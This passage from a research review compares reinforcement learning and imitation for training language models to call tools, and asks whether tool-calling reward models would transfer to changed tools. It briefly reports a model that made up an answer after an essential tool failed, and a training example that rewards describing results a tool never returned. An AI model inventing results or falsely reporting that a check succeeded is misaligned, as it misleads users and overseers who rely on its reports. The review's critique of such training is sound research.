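Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation overall in the three Qwen models and tied with it in the Llama model. The ability to decline to make a call improved in two models and worsened in the other two. The smallest model's high starting score on declining is misleading because the model could seldom write a correct call, so it probably passed many of these items by default.

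Qian and colleagues write that half of their training examples come from a dataset that teaches when to call a tool and when to answer directly. The model had therefore practised something close to recognizing unsuitable tools, although they describe that goal as absent from training.

Part of the overall gain may come from learning the format of ToolRL's prompt. With that prompt, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.0 and 53.5 percent on two of BFCL's main categories. In *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same untrained model with a minimal prompt and got 84.2 and 72.2 percent. ToolRL's trained model scored 86.2 and 74.9 percent, only two to three points higher than the untrained model with the minimal prompt.

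ToolRL's other test gave the models a web search tool and questions that require several facts, a setting not explicitly included in training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 69.6 percent correctly before training, 72.0 percent after reinforcement learning and 30.4 percent after imitation. Nearly all of reinforcement learning's lead over imitation therefore comes from imitation lowering the score. The scores are consistent with a test of 125 questions, which would mean that reinforcement learning added only three correct answers. The smaller Qwen models gained more from reinforcement learning, 8.0 points with 3 billion parameters and 23.2 with 1.5 billion.

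*Tool Zero* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning, without prior imitation, to models that had no earlier training in following instructions. The reward first encouraged exploration and later favoured precise calls. The paper reports a gain of over 7 percent compared with both imitation alone and imitation followed by reinforcement learning, in tests within and across datasets. A test on another dataset can change the tools, requests and format together, so the overall gain may not separate their effects. It also doesn't separate the decision to call a tool from the ability to write the call.

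Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, used ToolRL's 4,000 examples with a stricter reward. The model earns 0.4 for a correct tool name, and only then can it earn 0.3 for the right argument names and another 0.3 for the right values. They also chose examples near the limit of the model's current ability. MATCH scored 62.9 percent on BFCL, compared with 57.7 percent for their own run of ToolRL. They cite earlier work to say that imitation generalizes poorly to unseen tools and argument structures, but they did not hold out specific tools or structures themselves.

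MATCH's result on unsuitable tools is more interesting for transfer. Liu, Yin and colleagues left examples with a direct answer out of reinforcement learning, and their reward doesn't penalize surplus calls. The model still improved from 62.7 to 80.4 percent on items where it should make no call. It may have learned to compare a request with the tool descriptions more carefully, which would help both when a call is needed and when it isn't. The effect depends on the reward, though, because the score was only 62.9 percent with an all-or-nothing reward and the same method of choosing examples.

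### Rewards for individual tool calls

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, report that rewarding each call separately helps a task-solving model adapt to unseen tools. Their reward model scores each call in the task-solving model's record but makes no calls itself. It was trained on labels written by DeepSeek-R1. A call counts as good only if it was necessary and well written. For example, a program that multiplies 8 × 0.25 × 2 × 0.125 counts as unnecessary because the calculation is easy by hand.

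When Ma, Yang and colleagues rewarded only well-written calls, a 3-billion-parameter model made 3.96 searches per question and averaged 31.1 percent correct. When they also required the calls to be labeled necessary, it made 2.75 searches and averaged 34.9 percent. This reward reflects the benefit of checking more closely than one based only on the final answer, although sums that DeepSeek-R1 labels easy may be hard for a much smaller model.

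In the transfer test, models trained only with search attempted mathematics problems using Python. The additional reward raised average accuracy from 33.1 to 36.0 percent with one training algorithm and from 35.2 to 39.8 percent with GRPO. These averages give a set of apparently 40 problems the same weight as much larger sets. Pooling all the problems gives gains of 2.9 and 4.4 points, or about 1.5 and 2.3 standard errors, so the improvement is probably real but small.

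In this comparison, models given one kind of search training were better at mathematics with Python than models given another kind. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, which may have been better than both. The highest score on MATH500 was 56.6 percent, while Xu, Li and colleagues measured 76.6 percent for untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without tools. Ma, Yang and colleagues trained search models from the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. If the larger one took this test, search training or the new prompt lowered its score by about 20 points. Because there are no call counts, the better model may also have reasoned better and seldom run Python.

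### Noisy, missing and reformatted output

Faulty tool output seems to be harder for models than a changed interface. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) altered the tool interface, the user's request, the tool's output or the runtime environment in 15,456 test cases. Across seven models, altered output was the main cause of failure.

In Lv and colleagues' experiments, how well models coped with a changed tool depended on the kind of change. Models trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation could both read a table or a raw log in place of the usual structured record. Empty results hurt both models, and the effect grew as training went on. When a call returned a notice that the tool was obsolete, with the name of its replacement, the reinforcement-learning model switched to the new tool, while the imitation model tended to continue as if the first call had worked. But when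 an essential tool failed completely, the reinforcement-learning model often acknowledged the error and still made up an answer.

Xu, Li and colleagues trained models on such problems with a method called COVERT, which modifies simple tasks that have a known correct call and answer. It may add similar but useless tools, phrase the request indirectly, or replace the request with one that no tool suits. It may also bury the tool's output in system logs, change the output's format, or replace the output with an error. The benchmark tools differed from the training tools in both schema and subject, so this is a better test of transfer to new tools than ToolRL's or MATCH's.

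| Model | BFCL overall | ACEBench overall | BFCL, no suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 54.1% | 42.6% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, COVERT | 57.2% | 51.2% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 56.5% | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, COVERT | 59.9% | 59.3% | 81.2% |

The gains are moderate and consistent on both BFCL and ACEBench, a second benchmark of tool calls. On BFCL, the decision not to call a tool improved most. COVERT had trained that decision directly, but with other tools. On BFCL items where a tool does suit the request, the larger model's score fell from 83.3 to 72.2 percent. These percentages fit a set of only 18 items, so the drop is two items and is weak evidence of excessive caution.

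Xu, Li and colleagues didn't train separate models on each type of change, so it isn't clear whether practice with noisy output caused the improvement. In one of their printed examples, the tool returns only maintenance notices, yet the final answer describes a finished 12-week calendar with 36 posts. Rewarding a model for matching that answer would encourage it to invent results. A reward model that learned to do the same might report that a check had succeeded when the tool had returned nothing relevant.

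### Why these results may not hold for reward models

Searches for tests with renamed tools and changed schemas found only studies of task-solving models, though a test on a tool-calling reward model may exist. AgentV-RL comes closest by switching from Python to web search, but it also changed the task. Themis was trained with missing output in 1 percent of cases, which does not test how it handles unfamiliar output.

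A task-solving model often can't finish without the tool. If it has to change an order and writes the call in the wrong format, the order stays unchanged and the model fails the test. A reward model can always give a verdict from the text alone, so it could stop calling a renamed tool and lose only a few points of accuracy, or none on items where calling it rarely mattered.

Software that validates tool calls can catch some of these failures. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studied renamed fields, outdated examples and added tools, and found that a validator could detect most of the resulting errors in the main model it tested. But a validator can't detect when a reward model should have made a call and didn't.

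Deciding when not to call a tool is also different for a judge. BFCL, like When2Call, tests whether any available tool suits the request. A judge can use a search engine to check almost any factual answer, so a model could score perfectly on BFCL's items and still look up every date it already knows.

Writing the tool's input is also harder for a reward model. In most of these tests, the user's request contains the values that the tool needs, but a reward model has to find the doubtful claim in the answer it is judging and turn it into a query or a program. ToolRL and MATCH trained on examples with the correct calls, while most reward models learn only from correct verdicts, so they may make less use of tool schemas.

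Testing a reward model directly would be fairly simple. Researchers could give OpenReward the same items twice, once with its usual search function and once with a renamed function that takes nested arguments. If its search policy transfers, its decisions to search should agree between these runs about as often as between two runs with the original function. To separate the causes of failure, Liu, Tan and colleagues reran their tests and executed calls written in the wrong format whenever the intended action was clear. If OpenReward's accuracy recovered under that rule, its policy for when to search would still work, and it would only need to learn the new format.
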